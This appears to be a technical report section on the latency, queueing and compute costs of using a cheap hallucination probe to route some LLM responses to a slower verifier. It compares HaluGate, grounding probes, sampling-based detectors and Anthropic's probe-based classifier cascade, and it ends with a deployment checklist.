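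The verifier's time deserves at least as much attention. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* reports that a language model running on the operator's own machines takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to check a response, and GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds. When Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers, most language models took a median of 1 to 10 seconds per bibliography entry, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, took about 19. A 19-second verifier would raise the mean delay at the invented service to 6.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues also ran a rule-based checker first and passed only the entries it couldn't settle to a language model. This caught 97% to 99% of hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones. They treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

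### Why the mean misleads

No user of the invented service waits 0.54 seconds longer. About 64% wait an extra millisecond and 36% wait an extra 1.5 seconds.

Percentiles of the added delay show this better than the mean. If the probe flags more than 5% of responses, the 95th percentile is the full verifier time, and if it flags more than 1%, the 99th percentile is too. Every threshold in the earlier trade-off table flags at least 8% of responses, so the 95th percentile is 1.5 seconds at all of them. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of users who wait, but each of them still waits 1.5 seconds.

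The total response time changes less abruptly, because some flagged responses are short. Suppose generation takes 1 to 5 seconds, with all times equally likely, and the probe flags short and long responses equally often.

| Flag share | 95th percentile of total time | 99th percentile of total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8 s | 5.0 s |
| 1% | 4.8 s | 5.0 s |
| 5% | 4.9 s | 5.7 s |
| 35.8% | 5.9 s | 6.4 s |

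A probe that uses the minimum token score tends to flag long responses more often. The verifier then delays the responses that were already slowest, and 95th-percentile latency can rise by the full 1.5 seconds.

#### How long users will wait

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites old rules of thumb for computer systems: a reply within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within 1 second doesn't interrupt a train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. To test whether such limits apply to chat assistants, the researchers gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and showed the first token after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay didn't change how people used the assistant, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful than the others did.

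This is weak evidence that a service can add 20 seconds without harm, because the participants had tasks to complete and ordinary users can leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. When congestion slowed the first exchange, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, with most of the drop in the slowest fifth of waits. At that rate, lengthening a response from 3 seconds to 4.5 would lower that chance by less than one percentage point, from a base of about 22%.

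An extra 1.5 seconds therefore looks tolerable in a chat service, at least if its responses aren't already slow. It would be harder to accept in a service like web search, where people notice delays above roughly 1 second, according to Tan and colleagues.

### Verifier capacity and queues

A verifier, meaning a process that checks one response at a time, takes 1.5 seconds per flagged response. If no verifier is free, the response waits longer. The hypothetical service makes 35,800 verifier calls a day, which is 53,700 seconds of work. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that work keeps 0.62 of a verifier busy on average. At three times the average load, the service needs 1.9 verifiers.

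Even with two verifiers, flagged responses often have to wait because they arrive irregularly. The table shows the busy period in a standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and checking times that vary widely around a mean of 1.5 seconds.

| Verifiers | Share of time each is busy | Flagged responses that have to queue | Mean wait before the check starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 90% | 10 s |
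| 3 | 62% | 38% | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 47% | 14% | 0.1 s |

If every check took exactly 1.5 seconds, the waits would be about half as long. Even so, adding a third verifier would save users whose responses are flagged several seconds, while speeding up the probe could save them at most a millisecond.

A rise in the flag share can also overload a system that runs this close to capacity. If the base rate doubles, or the scores drift down slightly, the flag share rises from 35.8% to 41.8%. Two verifiers then can't keep up at three times the average load. The queue grows by about 425 responses an hour, and after one hour a newly flagged response waits more than five minutes. With three verifiers, the mean wait rises only to about 1 second.

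A verifier on a GPU can check more responses in the same time by batching them, because larger batches use the GPU more efficiently, but each response waits longer while the batch is collected. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes this trade-off in a system that checks steps of a model's reasoning. The system limits this wait by postponing a check at most six times.

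If the verifier shares GPUs with the language model, flagged responses can also slow down the others. *LLM-42* (2026) measured this for a different check, which makes a model's output reproducible. At 12 requests a second, median latency rose by 3% when 2% of the traffic needed the check, and kept rising as that share grew. The hypothetical service would send more than a third of its traffic to the verifier, so running the verifier on separate hardware seems safer.

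### When the probe saves time

An operator could drop the probe and verify every response. The probe makes the average response faster if probe time plus flag share × verifier time is less than the verifier time alone, that is, when

$$\text{probe time} < (1 - \text{flag share}) \times \text{verifier time}$$

For the invented service, the limit is 0.642 × 1.5, or 0.96 seconds. Probes that take 1 millisecond and 180 milliseconds are both well under it. At a miss rate of 1%, where the probe flags 72.6% of responses, the limit falls to 0.41 seconds.

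The probe also reduces the load at three times average traffic from 5.2 verifiers to 1.9. But the 95th and 99th percentiles of the added delay are 1.5 seconds with or without the probe, so it improves the slowest cases only if it shortens the queue.

The service saves its users about 96,000 seconds of waiting a day, but 1,000 hallucinations a day never reach the verifier. A verifier that catches 80% of hallucinations would have stopped 800 of them, so users together save two minutes of waiting for each hallucination that it would have caught. Accepting those errors to save that time is reasonable for film trivia but far too risky for drug doses.

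### Faster and slower alternatives

#### HaluGate

The result of the break-even rule changes when the verifier is fast. HaluGate checks responses against the results of tools, such as database lookups, without a probe or a large language model. Its first classifier takes a median of 12 milliseconds to pick out the requests that need checking. The second takes 45 milliseconds to mark unsupported words in the response, and the third takes 18 milliseconds to decide whether the tool result contradicts them. vLLM puts the total at 76 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond to extract the tool result, with a 99th percentile of 162 milliseconds.

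Both totals are sums of the figures for the separate steps. A request is seldom slow at every step, so the true 99th percentile may be lower for requests of the same size. But detection takes longer with more context, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. vLLM also claims that skipping the 35% of requests that aren't factual makes the system 72.2% more efficient. That doesn't follow from its own figures, since skipping them should save about 35% of the detection work unless they are unusually long.

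With a 76-millisecond verifier and the same flag share, a probe has to take less than 49 milliseconds to save any time. A probe is hardly worth adding in this case, because running the verifier on every response adds less than a tenth of a second to each. However, HaluGate needs a tool result or a retrieved document to compare with. If a model answers a factual question from memory, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified.

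#### A probe on a second model

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) also checks responses against source documents, but with a probe. A separate language model reads the documents, the question and the finished response in one pass, and a linear probe scores its activations. On an A100 GPU, the pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds, depending on the size of the reading model, and the probe took less than 0.5 milliseconds. The probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.840 and 0.864 for two detectors that read only the text and took 53 and 81 milliseconds.

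All these times are well below the 0.96-second limit, so any of these detectors could filter responses for a 1.5-second verifier. Averaging the scores of the largest probe and the better text detector raised the AUROC to 0.924. Running two detectors at once took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone, although Rathmayr and colleagues had first assumed it would take no longer. An operator who plans to run two checks at once therefore needs to time them together to know the actual delay.

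#### Detectors that sample several answers

Other detectors ask the language model the same question several times. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes two of them: semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning, and SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many contradict the original response.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, report that published sampling-based methods use 5 to 20 samples. They estimate that five samples of a 4-second response take 20 seconds, but that assumes the model writes them one after another. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a measured time of 5.9 seconds per response for semantic entropy with Mistral-7B on short questions about films, including 1.35 seconds to group the answers.

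The hypothetical service could generate five samples at the same time as the response. They would all finish at about the same time, so the added delay would be only the time needed to group the samples, perhaps 1.35 seconds. That is still over the 0.96-second limit, so using this detector as a first filter would make the average response slower than verifying everything. The service would also have to generate 600,000 responses a day instead of 100,000. The detector is better suited to the verifier's job, where it would run only on flagged responses.

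A filter can also be too weak to save much time. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose scoring responses by how unusual their words are. This takes 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor, but its AUROC for finding faulty passages in summaries was only 0.585. If scores follow the bell curves, a filter that weak would have to flag 84% of responses to miss only 10% of hallucinations. The mean delay would be 1.26 seconds, more than twice the delay with the invented probe.

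### Holding, streaming or checking afterwards

Holding every response until the check finishes also means users see nothing while the model writes. There are two main alternatives.

| Design | When the first text appears | What happens to a flagged response | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold until checked | After 3 s, or 4.5 s if flagged | The user sees only the checked version | Drug doses, legal filings, responses that trigger a payment |
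| Stream, then correct | As the model starts writing | A warning or correction follows about 1.5 s after the end | Chat and research tools with a human reader |
| Stream, check later | As the model starts writing | The result goes into a log or a later message | Early drafts, quality monitoring |

Holding a response until the probe has checked it is the right choice when a false statement can do harm as soon as it leaves the service. For example, if software pays an invoice based on the response, a correction 1.5 seconds later is too late.

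Holding a response back may also make a good answer look worse to human readers. When a prompt on compar:IA repeated an earlier one, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or showed a stored one all at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once, and visitors more often called them superficial or incorrect when they were shown all at once. The size of the effect may differ for held responses, which, unlike stored ones, appear only after a wait. Still, the result suggests releasing a held response at a readable pace instead of all at once.

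Streaming with a later correction works well for people because they read more slowly than the model writes. A 300-token response takes about a minute to read, and the verifier's result arrives 4.5 seconds after generation starts, when most readers are still on the first lines. Someone who copies the text immediately may miss the correction. The warning also has to appear in the page or the conversation. HaluGate can put warnings in an HTTP header, but a server normally sends the header before the text, so it would have to hold the response until the verifier finishes.

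Checking flagged responses after they are sent adds no delay and needs the least capacity. One verifier could work through the day's 35,800 flagged responses in about 15 hours, however unevenly they arrived. A later check doesn't protect the person who has just read the answer, but it can correct a stored document before the next reader opens it.

#### Starting the check early

A service that must hold each response until it is checked can shorten the wait by starting the verifier before the model finishes writing. A probe that uses the minimum token score can trigger the verifier at the first token that scores at or below the threshold. If that token is equally likely to appear at any point in the 3 seconds of generation, the mean delay for a flagged response falls from 1.5 seconds to about 0.4 seconds, because a check that starts in the first half finishes before the response does. This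 assumes that the verifier needs only the text written so far. Suspicious claims later in the response would need their own checks.

*VeriRouter* (2026) measured this kind of overlap for a system that proves which model a service selected for a request. The system created a proof for every turn of a conversation while the model was writing, so 84% of the proof time added no delay. The rest added 4.1 seconds to an average turn of 28.7 seconds. The percentage increase was higher for short responses, which leave less time for the overlap.

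The earliest possible check uses only the question. Bhatnagar and colleagues built a system that checks this way and sends uncertain questions to a stronger model. Confident answers have no added delay. The researchers report that the delay before a switch is less than the time needed to generate one token, but this excludes the time the stronger model then takes to answer.

Early scores are also less accurate. On professional multiple-choice questions, scores from the first 5% of the answer had an AUROC 4.9 points lower than scores from the full answer. If AUROC fell similarly at the invented service, from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of responses flagged at a 10% miss rate would rise from 35.8% to 47.4%. The operator would have to weigh starting earlier against running more checks.

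### Anthropic's production figures

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for a system built in the same way, although it screens conversations with Claude models for harmful content, not hallucinations. Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this overhead and refusal rate limited how widely Anthropic could deploy them.

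They first had a small classifier read all traffic and send about 10% to a larger one, which used about three times as much compute per conversation. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, they ran this version in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real conversations alongside the existing system. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. For escalated conversations, the final decision used a weighted combination of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score.

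If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the earlier cascade uses 1/3 for the small classifier and 0.10 for the escalated conversations, or 0.43 in total. Screening with the probe uses close to zero, which leaves only the 0.055 for escalated conversations. That is about one eighth as much compute, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

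These figures all measure compute rather than waiting time, and the two can differ greatly, so an operator needs a separate limit for each. An escalated conversation might take a second longer while average compute rises by only 1%. A badly connected probe can slow every token with almost no extra arithmetic, while generating five samples in parallel adds a lot of compute but little delay.

The 5.5% is also a poor target for a hallucination probe, because hallucinations are much more common than harmful conversations. At the invented service, a probe that flagged only 5.5% of responses would miss about 61% of the hallucinations. Flagging 35.8% would take much more compute. If a second of checking used as much compute as a second of writing, the verifier would add 18% to the service's compute, not far below the overhead of Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

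### A checklist for deployment

1. Decide what a flag does. Hold the response if a false claim could do harm before a correction arrives. Otherwise, stream it and correct it later.
2. Set separate limits for the delay of a flagged response, the mean delay, the added compute and the miss rate.
3. Measure the probe's overhead at peak load. Time the verifier on flagged responses, which may be longer than average, and record its 95th and 99th percentiles.
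4. Calculate the largest flag share that the delay and compute limits allow, and compare it with the share that the miss-rate limit requires. If the required share is larger, no threshold will work. The operator then needs a better probe, a faster verifier or a different design.
5. Compare the result with verifying everything. If the verifier takes less than about a tenth of a second and the service can afford the calls, leave the probe out.
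6. Buy enough verifier capacity for the busiest hour with a higher flag share than expected. Keeping each verifier below about 70% busy is a reasonable starting point for a small group.
7. Choose what happens when the queue is too long or the verifier fails. A chat service might release the response with a warning after 5 seconds, while a service that gives drug doses should withhold it.
8. Run the probe and the verifier on live traffic for a few weeks without acting on the results. Check the flag share, the delays and a random sample of unflagged responses against the limits before turning the system on.
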